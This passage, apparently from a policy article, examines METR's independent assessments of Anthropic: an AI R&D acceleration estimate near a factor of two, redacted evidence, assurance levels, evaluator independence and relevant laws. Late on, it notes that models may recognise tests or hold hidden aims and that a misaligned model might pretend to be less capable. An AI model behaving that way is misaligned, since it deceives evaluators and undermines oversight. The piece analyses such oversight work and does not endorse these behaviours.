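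The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

"Less than two" is accurate for a measurement of 1.97, but "about two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested. The public report also didn't mention that the true figure might be above two. Anthropic's doubts that the figure was that high make this omission less serious, but the report didn't mention those either.

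The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

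METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic filed an amended S-1 stating that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

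Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She thought the threshold had already been crossed. The published figures fit her view but don't prove it, since 1.9 is slightly below 2 and METR's comparison period may not be the one the policy requires. The timing also doesn't prove that METR's work caused Anthropic's announcement, because the company had already said it was close.

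### Who decided what the public could see

Anthropic's control over METR's publications has varied. The company could cut any passage from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or stop its publication, but did neither. METR published the review on 20 October, and the reviewers made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments. They had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced its new policy, and they had seen only the company's internal report.

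Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that, under a new policy announced on 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and gave up its veto over publication. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions.

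A redaction right can be almost as powerful as a veto if the company uses it widely. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, but METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material was important to the findings. This improves on Evolv's edited report, whose readers could not tell that the company had removed anything.

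METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It included a table of what METR could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence included some important intermediate measurements and estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how much more Anthropic was getting out of the same amount of computation. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

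According to METR, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw it were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same files.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and could help rival laboratories speed up.

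This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have. Anyone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly should not want one company's methods to spread to the rest. But the reason applies much more strongly to methods than to aggregate figures. Rivals could copy a new training technique from a description of it, while from a yearly rate of algorithmic progress they would mostly learn that progress was possible. Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping both secret, so outsiders can't tell how many redactions it made for safety.

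In 2025, METR examined Anthropic's redactions and called them justified, but in November 2026 it reported Anthropic's reason for redacting without endorsing it.

Anthropic also narrowed METR's work. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Readers know this only because METR told them. A company can easily exaggerate how much it devotes to safety, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked its figure.

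METR's earlier work with several companies had a similar weakness. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. But a company could leave the pilot without METR disclosing it. A fifth company could have joined, disliked what METR was finding and left without the public knowing. As in Project AIR's comparison of medical software, this would make the published results look better than the industry as a whole.

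### AI Assurance Levels

"METR reviewed it" can mean that a few people read one report or that a team spent eleven weeks with internal data. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences clear. A level describes how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is, so an audit at the highest level could find that a company is dangerous.

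- **Level 1** is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, in which the auditors have some private information but take a lot of what the company tells them on trust.
- **Level 2** adds deeper access to private information and covers the organisation as well as its models.
- **Level 3** requires more extensive access over a longer period, so that the auditors can confirm more of the evidence themselves.
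- **Level 4** is continuous, and should work even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditors.

The paper treats level 1 as close to the best practice of the time and recommends it for leading developers in general, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The highest level would need technical methods that are not ready, possibly including attestation.

METR has not claimed a level for its work at Anthropic. Its first three reviews look most like level 1, because METR was mainly testing arguments that the company had written. The November assessment had several features of level 2, including interviews, internal measurements and a question about the whole research operation. But Anthropic could refuse requests, and METR did not run the unreleased models, so the assessment probably falls between levels 1 and 2.

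It was far below level 4. Anthropic could have misled METR by leaving a bad result out of the files, and METR might not have noticed, though there is no sign that this happened. The employee-like access that began in October could support a higher level if it continues, because people who work in an office for months and use the company's internal tools are harder to deceive than people who receive selected documents.

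### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), the most forceful critic of the arrangement, concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms and before METR published its November findings.

Part of the criticism is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

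*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR lives on donations and refuses payment from the companies it assesses. That is stricter than financial auditing, in which the audited company pays the auditor. But METR accepts free tokens, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through RAND, a research organisation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR but admits to having no proof.

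METR's public criticism of Anthropic is the strongest sign that it isn't just trying to please the company. METR said that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion, that the August report could have been more informative, and that the company had hidden most of the best evidence.

This record is limited, however, because in every review METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low. METR may well have been right, but nobody has yet seen what would happen if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. The main finding in November was also not clearly bad for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares and could expect some investors to welcome faster progress. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

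Gyges's point about staff numbers is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half full-time staff can study one question well, but they can't watch a company of that size. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. More evaluators would help, especially if several examined the same question separately.

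The most serious problem is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Amodei's comparison with banking makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank can't expel its government supervisor for writing an unwelcome report. Anthropic lists independence among its requirements for evaluators (they should not own shares in the company, for example), but that doesn't stop an evaluator from worrying about losing access. Anthropic's own proposal from mid-2026, with licensed evaluators and pooled funding, would address the funding problem, but it would protect access only if the law also took away the company's right to refuse.

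Secrecy would be less of a problem if someone with public authority could see the whole report. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena it, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Officials could then check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors. They would need technical help, and most people with the right skills work for AI companies or organisations like METR.

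A further objection is that outside reviewers still depend heavily on tests of how a model behaves. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such tests can't rule out a hidden aim, and METR's concern in March about models that recognise tests supports their argument. Access to internal records helps, because compute figures, training measurements and interviews don't depend on the model's honesty. But METR's main estimate of Anthropic's pace comes from benchmark scores. In its 2025 review, METR disagreed with Anthropic's view that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less capable. If recent models were doing that, Anthropic's pace would be faster than METR estimated.

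Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. The November assessment is hard to repeat. Another team could use METR's graph to repeat the published part of the analysis, but it would need Anthropic's permission to repeat the rest.

### What the law requires

None of this access was compulsory. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved, much as the signatories in Seoul could. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so the state can act on a dishonest report if it discovers one. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act,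 that December, and it takes effect in 2027.

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice published in July 2025, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test each such model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Companies send the results to the EU's AI Office but do not have to publish them in full.

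These rules mainly address the risks of particular models and would not have required Anthropic to let anyone measure how fast its research was progressing. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public evidence on the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, and that the new transparency laws did not focus on such automation.

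US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. The draft bill from mid-2026 that Fathom compared with the companies' own proposals would have a government body license private testers. Neither had become law by December 2026, and no federal law required AI developers to let outside reviewers in.
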